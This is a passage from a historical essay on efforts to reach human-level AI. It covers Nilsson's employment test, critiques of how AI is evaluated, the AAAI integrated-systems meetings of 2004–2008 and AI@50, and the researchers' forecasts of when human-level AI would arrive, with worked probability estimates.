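Nilsson's last slide was a chart that he credited to Peter Hart, who had worked with him on the robot Shakey. It plots people's ages against the dates when AI matched their abilities. It puts a 40-year-old diagnostician at 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver at 2005, the year of the desert race. A ten-year-old comes next, with two question marks for the date. A straight line through the two dated points would reach the ten-year-old in about 2022, but two hand-picked points cannot support a forecast.

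AI had started with the abilities that people acquire last and was working back towards childhood. A specialist in blood infections can tell a programmer many of the rules he uses, because he learned them from teachers and books. Nobody can say how a ten-year-old recognises a friend from behind or knows when a joke has gone too far. For the employment test, this means that a job's wages and training are poor guides to how hard it is to automate, and that dishwashing might be automated later than proofreading. It also means that the hardest part of Nilsson's plan came first, because his machine had to start with most of what a child can do, and those abilities were at the far end of Hart's chart.

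### Tests that a beginner can take

In the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Nilsson's article, Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, complained that the Turing test gave researchers little guidance, because no program could pass it yet and a program's builders learned little when it failed. He considered it a goal rather than a test. He wanted challenges that were always slightly out of reach and that organisers made harder every year.

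Cohen's model was robot football. Its organisers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years, but the first tournaments took place on ping-pong tables, and every team had to field a complete system that could play a whole match, however badly. Cohen also proposed a program that writes a five-page report on any subject a user names. He called it Handy Andy, after a student who wrote other people's term papers for up to $25 a page. He also suggested testing machines on what American eight- and nine-year-olds have to master at school, such as long division, explaining why plants need light, or writing a persuasive letter. One example was his daughter's homework, a letter to Disney asking why the dragon always has to die. He admitted that marking such a letter is subjective, but a teacher can still check whether the writer takes a position and gives reasons for it.

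Nilsson's fraction partly meets the complaint, because machines can score 5 per cent long before they score 100. But Cohen's scoring principle is nearly the reverse of Nilsson's. Cohen would rather see a program play every two-person strategy game badly than play chess brilliantly. Under the employment test, a machine that did all 22 jobs badly would score zero, and one that did a single job well and no others would score 4.5 per cent. Cohen's principle is clearly better for a teachable machine in its early years, since children do many things badly before they do anything well. Grading each job on a scale instead of pass or fail would remove most of the difference.

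Laird, the developer of Soar, found a different weakness in such tests. He and Pat Langley of Arizona State University were among about a dozen researchers who met at the University of Michigan in October 2008 to discuss how to evaluate human-level systems. Laird, Wray and colleagues summarised the discussions in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*. They warned that good performance may show only how cleverly the engineers prepared the system's knowledge for the task. An evaluation should therefore also measure inputs, such as how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs before it can do something new.

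Suppose two systems can each do six of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's test, so both score 27 per cent. Programmers spent two years on each of the first system's jobs, whereas an office manager taught the second system its sixth job in a week. Only the second is the kind of system Nilsson wanted. Laird and colleagues used "instructability" for how well a system can take in knowledge from someone else, and "taskability" for how well it can start a new task without a programmer who understands its internal workings. They could not yet say how to measure either ability, or how to measure the variety of a set of tasks.

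### Bodies, licences and customers

At least half of the 22 jobs need hands. A program without a body would lose marks on the employment test because it could never wash a dish, however intelligent it was. One remedy, found in Nilsson's 1996 challenge, is to judge a machine only on the tasks that its own sensors and limbs allow. But this can inflate its score. If the desk program's six jobs are the only ones on the list that need no body, its score rises from 27 per cent to 100, so it is sensible to publish both figures.

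Robots would need a great deal of perception and common sense as well as hands. The Foresight Institute pointed out that the cleaner's job alone includes a test inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. According to its essay *AI*, on how close the field had come, no robot at the time was anywhere near passing the test.

Other jobs depend on legal standing. A financial examiner acts with an official's authority, and a marriage counsellor usually needs a licence. In his 2010 history, Nilsson wrote that people will have to decide which legal powers to give machines, as they already do for corporations and children. His employment test avoids this problem because it counts only ability, so a panel of experienced counsellors could judge an unlicensed machine's work. Counting only ability also resolves a case raised by AI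 Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Some diners may always prefer a human waiter, but that would be an odd reason to deny that machines had reached the human level.

A harder objection is that machines change the jobs they are used in. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what a person did, so measures of human-level ability may be useless for predicting which workers it will replace. The employment test can still measure ability despite this objection, but it fails as a forecast of employment, which is how many people would be tempted to read it.

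### Twenty-two narrow programs

A collection of narrow programs could score well on Nilsson's fraction, since 22 specialist programs, one for each job, would earn 100 per cent. The shortened form in which the test often circulates is much less demanding. The version in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* requires a machine to do one economically important job at least as well as people do, and a sufficiently good specialist program of the kind that plays chess could do that.

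In the 2008 lecture, Nilsson asked whether some combination of AI's separate skills would add up to human-level AI, and said only that people would have to wait and see. MIRI called such a combination a "Kludge AI" and imagined it as superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would not count as general because it could not solve fairly arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one subject to another.

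Changing the list of jobs would expose a program of this kind. Adams and colleagues therefore required a system to take on new tasks without reprogramming, though it was allowed to change its own structure if no programmer intervened. They contrasted this with Deep Blue and with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and have people score new data. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on an employee every time the work changed.

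A small change to the employment test would add this requirement. The examiners could choose the jobs after the builders had finished, and give the machine the same training as a new employee. A bundle of 22 programs would then score close to zero on 22 new jobs. A teachable machine might also do poorly at first, but its score would rise during training, and the speed of that rise would measure what Nilsson wanted to measure better than the fraction he proposed.

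## Meetings on human-level intelligence, 2004–2008

A machine that could learn one job after another, as Nilsson wanted, would have to see, talk, plan and remember, and use each ability to help the others. Most researchers worked on these abilities separately, in specialties with their own journals. Between 2004 and 2008, a series of meetings, most of them run by AAAI, brought together people who wanted to combine these abilities.

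The earliest meeting was a symposium called Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research, one of eight that AAAI held concurrently in Arlington, Virginia, on 22–24 October 2004. Its chairs were Patrick Winston of MIT and Cassimatis, whose cognitive substrate Nilsson later cited. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists fourteen papers in its entry *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* (2004), on subjects from circuits in the brain to common ground in dialogue.

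Allen Newell had made the complaint behind the symposium in 1973, when he told a gathering of leading psychologists that each of them was doing excellent work on a small part of human thought, but that nothing pulled the parts together. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) thought Newell's paper could be the rallying cry of the 2004 meeting.

### A sergeant who takes orders

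One of the most complete systems at the symposium came from the University of Southern California (USC), whose researchers were building "virtual humans" to train army officers. The trainee plays a lieutenant who drives into a Bosnian town and finds that one of his platoon's vehicles has hit a civilian car. A boy is badly hurt, his mother is frantic, a crowd is forming and a television crew is filming. The lieutenant has orders to help calm a disturbance elsewhere, so he must choose whether to stop or drive on. The trainee talks to life-sized characters while facing a curved screen that is 30 feet wide and 8 feet high, according to *Simulation Meets Hollywood*.

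*Toward Virtual Humans* (Swartout, Gratch and colleagues, 2006) describes characters that each work from a model of the task instead of a script. The model records the steps, what each step requires and achieves, who has to carry it out, and who has the authority to order it.

Suppose the lieutenant tells the sergeant to secure the area. The sergeant's program matches the words to one step in the larger task of helping the boy. It records that the lieutenant is committed to this step and that the sergeant now has a duty to do it and permission to start. The step fits the sergeant's own plan, so he agrees. He needs the squads, but their leaders are not listening yet, so the program sets a goal of starting a conversation, and he calls for their attention. He then gives three squads a sector to guard, stated as hours on a clock face, and sends the fourth to the accident. When the squads move,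 the program infers that they understood him and closes the conversation.

The system needed dialogue to take the order and a planner to work out that the squads had to be told about it. Combining the two was hard. Dozens of people took part, with a separate team for each large component, and every team was trying something new. Nobody could say in advance what information one component would be able to give another. If ten components send messages directly to one another, the programmers have to agree on formats for 45 pairs, and any advance may change several of them.

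The USC group used Soar to avoid this. All the components' rules read from and write to the same working memory, so one component can use another's unfinished results without any special arrangement. The components propose actions in parallel, and Soar selects one at a time. Speech recognition and three other language components stayed outside Soar because the researchers had built them on existing software.

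The emotion component gained the most from the shared memory. It followed a psychological theory in which people feel distress when an event threatens their goals, then cope by changing the situation or how they think about it. For example, someone may shift the blame, which turns distress into anger. To calculate this, a program needs a record of the goals, the threats to them and who is responsible, and the planner already kept these records.

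Bugs that arose between two components were hard to trace. The characters reacted in real time, so a tiny difference in timing could make them behave differently in two runs with identical inputs. Many researchers regarded joining components as a necessary evil, but Swartout and colleagues still concluded that it had raised new research questions and suggested solutions to old ones.

Their system supports that conclusion, though it was narrower than it looked. Its reasoning methods were general, but its model of the task covered only one accident. To turn the sergeant into a hospital receptionist, someone would have had to write another model, which is the work Nilsson wanted teaching to replace.

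### Intelligence tests for a robot

Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) wanted to unify AI by choosing the right tests. Their paper, *What Is Artificial Intelligence? Psychometric AI as an Answer*, defined the field as the attempt to build machines that score well on the tests psychologists give to people. They expected readers to find this absurdly narrow and replied that many of the tests are richer than people think. The idea had a precedent in Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, which solved the geometrical puzzles found in intelligence tests and was the largest program of the 1960s in Lisp, McCarthy's programming language.

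According to RPI, their robot, PERI, could pass some tests in which people handle objects to show their reasoning and motor control. Next they chose a task from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, that involves arranging pictures to tell a plausible story. The task requires common sense, such as knowing that people put up an umbrella after the rain starts, and that a man looking under a car is probably looking for something he dropped or for a leak. The two researchers hoped to produce such abilities almost entirely with automated logic.

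Psychologists trust these tests partly because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Nobody has a reason to expect the same of a robot whose builders knew the tasks beforehand, so PERI's scores were evidence of its ability on those tasks and little else. The picture task is better in this respect because examiners can easily draw stories the builders have never seen.

### The special issue of 2006

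In the summer of 2006 *AI Magazine* published a special issue (Vol. 27, No. 2) on the symposium's theme. Cassimatis and Winston edited it with Erik Mueller, a specialist in commonsense reasoning. Five of its seven articles had started as symposium papers.

Cassimatis's own article began with a program that answers questions about football schedules. A user might ask when the Pittsburgh Steelers play their first game after Thanksgiving, the next full moon or a daughter's birthday, so the program may need facts about holidays, the moon and the user's family. It also needs many methods, because the best techniques for recognising speech, parsing sentences and guessing a speaker's intentions differed and were hard to combine. Cassimatis called this the profusion problem.

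He thought evolution offered a solution. People reason well about aeroplanes, parliaments and stock markets, none of which existed when the human brain evolved, so they must be using mechanisms that developed for something else, probably for dealing with physical objects and with one another. These mechanisms make up his cognitive substrate. His first list of what they had to handle included time, space, cause, parts, categories, uncertainty, belief and desire.

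To test whether such mechanisms could support other abilities, Cassimatis used a model of simple physical reasoning to analyse grammar. If a vase falls from a shelf, something must have pushed it, even if nobody saw the push. Someone who later finds claw marks on the shelf and infers that a cat walked there has to decide whether the cat's walk and the push were the same event. Cassimatis treated spoken words as events too. In "John saw the man with the telescope", the last phrase has to belong to something earlier, and the listener has to decide whether John or the man had the telescope. The program made that choice with the mechanism it would use for the cat and the vase, so Cassimatis did not have to design a new algorithm for grammar.

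This was a clever demonstration, though parsing is only one of many abilities the theory has to cover. Cassimatis had also found the correspondence between grammar and physics himself, but he wanted machines to find such correspondences. He assumed that existing research on analogy would provide much of the solution.

His architecture, Polyscheme, joined methods more tightly than Soar did for the virtual humans. Each specialist component uses its own method, such as a neural network or a set of rules, but they all process the same statement at the same time. If the rules are about to assume that a box is empty, the specialist connected to the camera can supply contrary evidence before the next rule is applied.

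Langley's article argued for cognitive architectures in general, using his own architecture, Icarus, and the example of driving in a city. Kenneth Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs of Northwestern University relied on analogy, the ability Cassimatis had left to others. They called their system a Companion because they wanted it to work with a person over a long period and learn as an apprentice does.

In *Companion Cognitive Systems*, Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs (2008) use car keys to illustrate reasoning by analogy. Someone who has started one car with a key assumes that a key will start the next one, without needing a general theory of cars. A Companion searches its memory for a case that resembles the new problem and matches the two, part by part. It carries over facts from the old case that have no counterpart in the new one as guesses, and often uses logic to check them. Its background knowledge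 came from a research version of Cyc, with over 50,000 categories and several million facts. Schank had objected at St. Thomas that Cyc's axioms were wrong for making analogies, but Forbus and colleagues found them quite satisfactory for this purpose.

The strongest evidence for Companions came from physics. The Educational Testing Service tested a Companion on problems in the style of the Advanced Placement physics exam, which it administers to American high-school students. The program started with some algebra but no physics equations. It received worked solutions after each test and found every equation it used by analogy with one of them. The examiners varied the problems in six ways, from changing the numbers to requiring ideas from several earlier solutions.

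Learning from the worked solutions improved the Companion's initial performance on new problems by an average of 63.8 per cent. Most of the failures came from errors in representing the problems and gaps in its problem-solving strategies. After fixing these, the researchers repeated the experiment and got 98.5 per cent.

These figures measure improvement rather than exam scores. The second comes from a repeat of the test that the researchers ran themselves after seeing what had gone wrong. The Companion received the problems as statements in logic, so it did not have to read English.

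The same architecture also played strategy games. In Freeciv, where players build a civilisation, it learned to assign a city's workers to produce more food, and it ran its own experiments when no earlier case helped. It transferred strategies between board games with different structures. One design that could do both physics and board games was better evidence of generality than a high score in either. But programmers still had to write software to connect it to each new game.

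### Logic, statistics or psychology

AI@50 opened at Dartmouth a month after the special issue appeared, and the speakers disagreed about method, for example in work on language. Cassimatis had just derived a parser from reasoning about physical events, while Charniak told the conference that "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works."

McCarthy still favoured logic. Brachman defended it by quoting the 1955 proposal, which conjectured that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. He argued that this idea had been a basis for much of AI ever since. David Mumford, a mathematician known for his work on computer vision, answered that logic was too brittle and that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced it over the same fifty years. Both could be right about the history, since Brachman was describing an assumption that many researchers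 shared and Mumford was describing which programs had lasted.

A related disagreement was over whether AI needed to draw on human psychology. Langley insisted that AI had to return to its roots in psychology, in the spirit of Newell and Simon, to reach the human level. Peter Norvig of Google thought that search over the huge store of data on the Web was already making progress on traditional AI problems without resembling human thinking. He cited a system that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though nobody on its research staff spoke Arabic. Such a system learns which phrases tend to correspond from documents that exist in both languages.

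Norvig's example weakened the case for writing knowledge down by hand, since his colleagues knew no Arabic. It was less damaging to Langley's position, because a translator that works by matching phrases may still be unable to answer a simple question about what it has translated. Bobrow raised a more general objection two days later at the AAAI Fellows' Symposium. According to Chao and Aggarwal, he said that true understanding means being right about the particular case and not just right on average, and that statistics suit problems where there is enough information. A translator that gets nine sentences in ten right is useful, but a medical program with the same record might kill a patient, as MYCIN's advice on cholera probably would have.

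Other speakers backed neural networks or brain research. Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton, described more powerful networks, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the computer scientist Richard Granger thought that recent discoveries about the brain could guide the design of machines. Nilsson said that there were many routes to the summit. This was sensible advice when nobody knew which approach would work, but it did not help sponsors decide how to divide their money, and some approaches attracted more researchers than others. Statistical research had data, benchmarks and paying customers, whereas researchers who followed Langley's approach had to promise results much further off.

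### What the fellows proposed

The Fellows' Symposium, which began the day AI@50 ended, was more practical. Nilsson gave a talk called "Re-awaken the original dream", and on the second day small groups reported on what the field should do next.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, reported on architectures. His group found many, including Soar, ACT-R, Icarus and Minsky's society of mind, but no good way to compare them. Researchers claimed that their boxes and arrows were better than other people's, explained the brain better, or did better on a chosen test. According to Chao and Aggarwal, the group suggested that every five years researchers should take a current architecture, imagine it with the best components available, and work out where it would break. Those weak points would be the research agenda for the next five years.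 This was one of the most useful proposals of the weekend, because it would have given a sponsor a definite list of work to fund.

Russell's group also wanted a theory of why an architecture is good. One approach is to look for the "bounded-optimal" program, the best one that a particular computer can run with its limited speed and memory. For example, a robot might have a tenth of a second to avoid a falling box but a minute to plan its route. The best program for it may well combine a fast reflex with a slow planner, which would give the designer a reason to include both in the architecture. Researchers had found bounded-optimal programs for only a few interesting cases.

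Aaron Sloman's group thought the field lacked a common vocabulary. People argued about the best architecture without saying what it should be best for. Sloman proposed describing each design together with its "niche", meaning the requirements it has to meet, so that researchers could study which designs suit which niches and how a child's architecture grows into an adult's. He admitted he had made the same mistake, having spent 15 years on a complicated diagram of his own. Others at the symposium doubted that a shared framework was possible, because any framework commits its users to ideas about the mind that rivals reject.

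Langley's group dealt with incentives. It wanted open-source tools for building complete agents and shared test environments, simulated where robots were too expensive, each with a set of challenge tasks. Researchers would still study components but would evaluate the whole system. Prizes modelled on DARPA's driverless car race would reward success. The group also asked for a separate track for integrated systems at AAAI's conference and a foundation course to give doctoral students a picture of the whole field. These measures addressed Davies's complaint about the low standing of work on integrated systems.

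Marty Tenenbaum asked whether it was time to revive Shakey, the robot that Nilsson had worked on. His group decided against a new Shakey because robots could already get about. It also rejected anything like the car that had won the desert race, which was too specialised. The group wanted a general-purpose robot that people could teach. The robot would start with almost the same four abilities that Nilsson later took from Brooks, but with the social skills of a ten-year-old instead of an eight-year-old. It would also attract the public, as a robot football tournament in Japan had drawn 150,000 spectators.

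The group recorded a strong argument against its own idea. Blind people and children born without limbs develop a rich understanding of other minds, but children deprived of human company do not. Language and social contact therefore seem more central to human intelligence than hands and eyes, and a project that starts with hands might spend years in what the notes call an "engineering quagmire".

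Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a machine that reads the Web continuously and understands language better each day. He apparently bet a lobster dinner on the outcome. The program starts with a short list of names, such as cities, finds them on the Web, notes the phrases that surround them, and uses those phrases to find more names. The same facts appear on so many pages that the program can check a doubtful one against many others, and nobody has to label the examples.

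Errors are the main danger, because each round builds on the last. The phrase "flights to" will pick out Paris and Rome but also Portugal. If 95 per cent of the names found from correct names were right, and wrong names led only to other wrong ones, about 60 per cent of the names found in the tenth round would be cities. Mitchell's group could not agree on whether a program can learn to interpret language without a separate understanding of the world, or on how to tell whether it had succeeded. Minsky's doubt also applied, since people seldom write down what everybody knows.

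Lenhart Schubert's group also pointed out that ordinary logic can express that all dogs are friendly or that some are, but not that most are. A program that reads "Most dogs are friendly" and then learns that Snoopy is a dog should conclude that Snoopy is probably friendly. If it stored its reading in ordinary logic, it would lose much of what it had read.

### What the meetings changed

The meetings had little visible effect on funding. AAAI held a one-day seminar on AI funding alongside the 2004 symposia, and the National Science Foundation paid for much of the Fellows' Symposium. But the larger sums for integrated systems came from programmes that DARPA had already planned. Forbus and colleagues, for example, got money from DARPA's IPTO and from its transfer learning programme. DARPA ended its BICA programme within a year of the Fellows' Symposium.

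Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon explained that agencies had to justify their budgets to Congress, which likes schedules. Robert Kahn, a former director of IPTO, asked what deadline anyone would set for the search for intelligence. Nilsson wanted large groups for projects like telescopes and "small wild groups" for ideas. Bobrow replied that nobody can tell whether an idea will scale until somebody builds it into a larger system. McCarthy's proposal for individual fellowships fitted Nilsson's view, and Langley's wish for tools and test environments fitted Bobrow's. A sponsor could have paid for both, but the fellows did not agree on a joint request.

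The calls to return to human-level AI helped create places to publish. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, called in AI Magazine for the field to reunite around its original mission through integrated systems and grand challenges. AAAI followed its 2008 symposium on biologically inspired architectures with another in 2009. The organisers' stated aim, reported in Azevedo, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2010), *Reports on the AAAI 2009 Fall Symposia*, was still a computational equivalent of the human mind. Winston and Beal (2010), in *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, presented four more papers in an IEEE journal. These outlets helped a community to survive, and Forbus and Hinrichs (2017), in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, were still developing Companions more than a decade after the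 special issue. But separate symposia and special issues also made human-level AI look like one more specialty.

Testing changed least. AAAI held a symposium on evaluating architectures in 2007, but a year later Forbus and colleagues complained that the accepted measures of learning favoured programs that process a batch of examples over programs that learn while working with a person. They said this had held back the parts of their Companions architecture that interested them most, and suggested comparing how fast systems learn instead of how well they perform at the end.

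Langley organised another AAAI symposium in 2011, on cognitive systems, and opened it by asking why AI had gone astray. According to the EIS Blog's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), he gave four reasons: faster computers with more storage let "dumb methods" succeed on limited problems, numerical scores encouraged small improvements on familiar tasks, researchers suffered from "theorem envy", and narrow programs made money. AAAI members reviewed one another's papers, so they could have done something about the scores and the theorems, but they had no control over the speed of computers or the demand for narrow programs.

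## When they expected human-level AI

Most of the senior researchers who wanted their field to return to human-level AI did not think it was close. Those who gave dates gave wide ranges, and Minsky, who complained most forcefully, seems to have given no date.

At AI@50, five people who had attended the 1956 workshop answered the same question about what AI would be like in fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, expected computers to do more planning by then and to have something like feelings, but not to reach the human level. Trenchard More, who had retired from IBM, thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff, who had gone to the 1956 workshop to persuade the others that machine learning mattered, said really smart machines were not that far off and the danger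 was political. Minsky talked about the kind of researcher the field needed and named no year.

These are paraphrases, so "likely" may not have been McCarthy's word. The five men were also forecasting slightly different things, since imagination is harder to test than most abilities and a "really smart" machine might still be below the human level. All five were more cautious than the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told the conference it could be confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within twenty-five years.

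### The audience's vote

The conference also polled its audience. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, one of the seven questions was when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41 per cent chose "More than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "Never". At most 18 per cent chose an earlier date, and McCarthy and Solomonoff would both have belonged to that group.

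This vote is weak evidence of what experts thought, though people sometimes cite it as an expert survey. Nobody knows how many people voted. If 100 did, the usual margin of error on 41 per cent is about 10 points either way, and if only 30 did, it is about 18. In the conference programme, Dartmouth College (2006) thanks a company for an electronic audience response system that the organisers used extensively, so probably anyone in the hall could vote. The programme lists 32 speakers, but it also mentions 25 young postdoctoral researchers whose attendance DARPA funded. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI has pointed out that many of the voters were probably college students.

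The wording is a worse problem, because polling more people would not have fixed it. "Every aspect" echoes the 1955 proposal and sets a high standard. Someone who expected machines to do every job on Nilsson's list could still have voted "Never" because he thought no machine would be conscious. The 41 per cent who voted "Never" may therefore include people who had no doubts about the engineering.

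Respondents to later surveys expected human-level AI sooner. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) found seven surveys in which the typical respondent's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050, whereas the median answer at AI@50 was after 2056. The later surveys asked different people a different question, so the gap does not show that anyone changed their mind.

### Five years or five hundred

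Before the conference, in the slides for his talk of 23 March 2004, McCarthy asked whether people would ever reach human-level AI and answered "Sure." He also asked when, and answered "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In the abstract of his 2007 journal article, he wrote that new ideas were almost certainly needed and that nobody could reliably predict a date, "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He added, "I'd be inclined to bet on this 21st century." In his article for laymen, revised that November, he wrote that most AI researchers also thought new fundamental ideas were needed.

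McCarthy rejected the idea that a trend could predict when human-level AI would arrive. In his 2004 slides, he attached Kurzweil's name to the question of whether AI has a "Moore's law", a regular doubling like that of the number of transistors on a chip, and answered no. On 16 July 2006, the day after Kurzweil addressed the AAAI fellows, McCarthy gave them his own view under a heading that Chao and Aggarwal recorded as "When will we have human-level AI? Kurzweil's blunder". Their notes do not include his argument, but it was probably the one in his article for laymen, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them".

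If that were true, we could not use a chart of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. But it was a guess, and later evidence counts against it. Programs learned to recognise ordinary objects and to write fluently on machines many thousands of times faster than those of 1977. A cleverer program might have needed less computing power.

The need for a new idea widens a forecast because nobody can estimate the work that remains. Engineers who know how to build a bridge can list the remaining tasks and add up the time. Nobody can do this for an idea that no one has had. The simplest assumption is that the idea has the same chance p of turning up each year, and that human-level AI follows at once. For even odds over the 93 years from 2007 to 2100,

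1 − (1 − p)⁹³ = 0.5

which makes p about 0.75 per cent a year. At that rate the chance of success within five years is about 4 per cent, and the chance of waiting more than 500 years is about 2 per cent. So McCarthy could consistently treat both extremes as possible and still lean towards this century.

His answer at AI@50 was more optimistic. If "likely by 2056" means at least even odds over fifty years, p must be at least about 1.4 per cent, and the chance of waiting more than 500 years is at most about one in a thousand. Either he was more hopeful then than in his articles, or the paraphrase made him sound so.

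Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, dated a series of milestones, including the missing idea itself. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and machines that could improve themselves and understand English five to ten years later, between 1991 and 2045. Uncertainty about when the theory would arrive accounts for 49 of the 54 years in the second range, and the later engineering accounts for the other five. According to the essay's modern transcriber, the whole schedule implies human-level AI between about 2022 and 2076.

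That makes "not that far off" a little easier to interpret. Solomonoff was 80 and still working on machines that learn creatively when he told a student reporter that he expected "a lot of progress in the next few years" (*AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, The Dartmouth, 2006). He hoped AI would help cure cancer and AIDS.

### A goal without a deadline

McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson complained that hardly anyone was working on human-level AI, so they had little reason to expect it soon. McCarthy had described imitating the brain and studying the world's problems as two approaches in a race, and in 2007 he added that "both racers seem to be walking". He wanted faster progress, but nobody can tell from his remark how much work remained.

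They had also seen earlier forecasts fail, including some of their own. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade (quoted in Open Philanthropy 2016, a grant-making organisation's review of early predictions). Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. After AI@50, McCarthy told a journalist that he had hoped the 1956 meeting would make "a substantial dent" in the problem. He said it had not, mainly because "AI was a lot harder to develop than was anticipated" (Bradbury 2006, *It's a no-brainer*).

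Refusing to name a year was therefore sensible. Armstrong and Sotala later collected 95 predicted dates for *How We're Predicting AI* and found that the experts contradicted one another, which the pair had expected on theoretical grounds. But McCarthy was asking sponsors to pay for individual fellowships, and a sponsor who wants results within three years is unlikely to be persuaded by "maybe 500". His best answer was that a distant or unknown date makes basic research more urgent, because a missing idea will not turn up any sooner if everyone works on applications.

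Minsky came closest to giving a date in an interview with Discover in early 2007, when he described *The Emotion Machine* as a plan for a machine that could switch between ways of thinking. Given five good programmers, he said, "I think I could build it in three to five years." He was talking about his own architecture and did not say that the finished program would match a person. His estimate of 15 to 25 programmer-years looks low, since CALO alone had employed hundreds of researchers and Singh had spent years on parts of Minsky's design without finishing it. Minsky also expected his commonsense systems to make progress "pretty soon if we can get funding for it".

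He did estimate when people would need such machines. In a talk in Florida on 10 December 2007, Minsky (2008) argued that people were living longer, that there would soon be one young person for every fairly old one, and that "in just another twenty years or so" there would be a labour shortage. He had told *Discover* that smart robots would have to do the housework and grow the vegetables. These remarks put the need for robots at about 2027, but they do not show when he thought anyone would be able to build them. His notes of April 2008 list what programs still could not do, but do not include dates for when they would.

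### Nilsson's probabilities

Nilsson gave more dates than any of the others. In his 1984 article on employment, he wrote that many AI scientists believed machines would inevitably equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which means between 2004 and 2034. Readers of AI Magazine found this forecast hard to believe.

Robert Park of Ohio tried the sentence on friends who did not work with computers, and reported in *Letters to the Editor* (1985) that a typical response was "They've been watching too much television." Park thought that machines would probably never master a language just by listening to it, as children do, and doubted that they would do original AI research. Nilsson replied that he could not tell whether Park thought the problems were too difficult or thought that living minds had something no machine could have, and that he would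 not want to bet on either barrier holding. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania called the article the kind of fantasy researchers produce when they want funding, which Nilsson denied. Joop Schopman of Utrecht rejected the forecast but agreed that new technology would cause enormous unemployment. His point is useful because the economic half of Nilsson's argument does not depend on machines matching people in everything.

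When Nilsson published his article on the employment test in 2005, the earlier of the two dates had passed, and he said only that human-level AI was many years away. In the abstract of his 2006 talk at AI@50, he wrote that most of the "climbers" still pursuing the goal agreed that it "might even take another fifty years or longer". In the 22 years since 1984, the later date had moved from 2034 to at least 2056. Both times he was reporting what colleagues believed, and he may not have shared the confidence of the 1984 estimate. He ended the abstract by writing that the summit was still there, however long it took.

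Nilsson gave his own estimates in a 2012 interview. The interviewer asked for the years by which he would assign a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance to roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable politics and economics. Nilsson objected that intelligence has many parts and that machines were already ahead in some, such as chess and integral calculus. He instead estimated, based on his employment test, when AI would be able to do "around 80% of these jobs as well or better than humans perform". His answers, which he called "maybe hasty", were 2030 for 10 per cent, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2100 for 90 per cent. Hector Levesque, who had spoken alongside Brachman at AI@50, answered the original question with "No idea."

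Nilsson's years make it possible to work out the chance he implied for 2026, but this takes an assumption, because 2026 comes before the first of them. Suppose that the chance was zero in 2012 and rose in a straight line to 10 per cent in 2030. Then

chance by 2026 = 10% × (2026 − 2012) ÷ (2030 − 2012) = 10% × 14 ÷ 18 ≈ 8%

A straight line gives too much probability to the early years, since few people in 2012 thought that machines might be doing most jobs in 2013. Nilsson's three waiting times were 18, 38 and 88 years, each a little more than twice the one before, so a bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time fits them well. That curve rises more slowly at first and gives about 4 per cent for 2026. On either estimate, he thought human-level AI by then was improbable but not absurd.

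Nilsson's estimate rises by 40 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, so the same straight-line method gives about 55 per cent for 2056. This fits McCarthy's "likely but not assured" fairly well, though the two men were using different definitions of human-level AI.

Again using the employment test as the measure, Nilsson put the chance that a human-level machine would improve itself to a massively superhuman level at 5 per cent within hours, 50 per cent within days and 90 per cent within five years. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, so the last figure implies at least a 45 per cent chance of a massively superhuman machine by 2055. Yet he put the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless he thought that a machine could be far better than people at their jobs and still have little power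 over them. He still wanted work on making AI safe to begin at once and to grow as human-level AI came closer.

The 80 per cent threshold also makes Nilsson's forecast depend heavily on robots. It comes to about 18 of the 22 jobs on his sample list, and at least 11 of the 22 are manual. Machines would therefore have to do about seven of the manual jobs, such as cleaning hotel rooms, washing dishes or helping a roofer. Kurzweil's machine only had to hold a conversation, so it could have been built on time without bringing Nilsson's date much closer.

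## What became of the proposals and tests, 2009–2026

McCarthy died in October 2011, Minsky in January 2016 and Nilsson in April 2019. By then, colleagues who shared their aim had started a conference, written a roadmap and agreed on a model of the mind. Other researchers, few of whom had paid much attention to the calls, were building programs that could do things the three men had listed as missing.

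### A conference, a roadmap and a standard model

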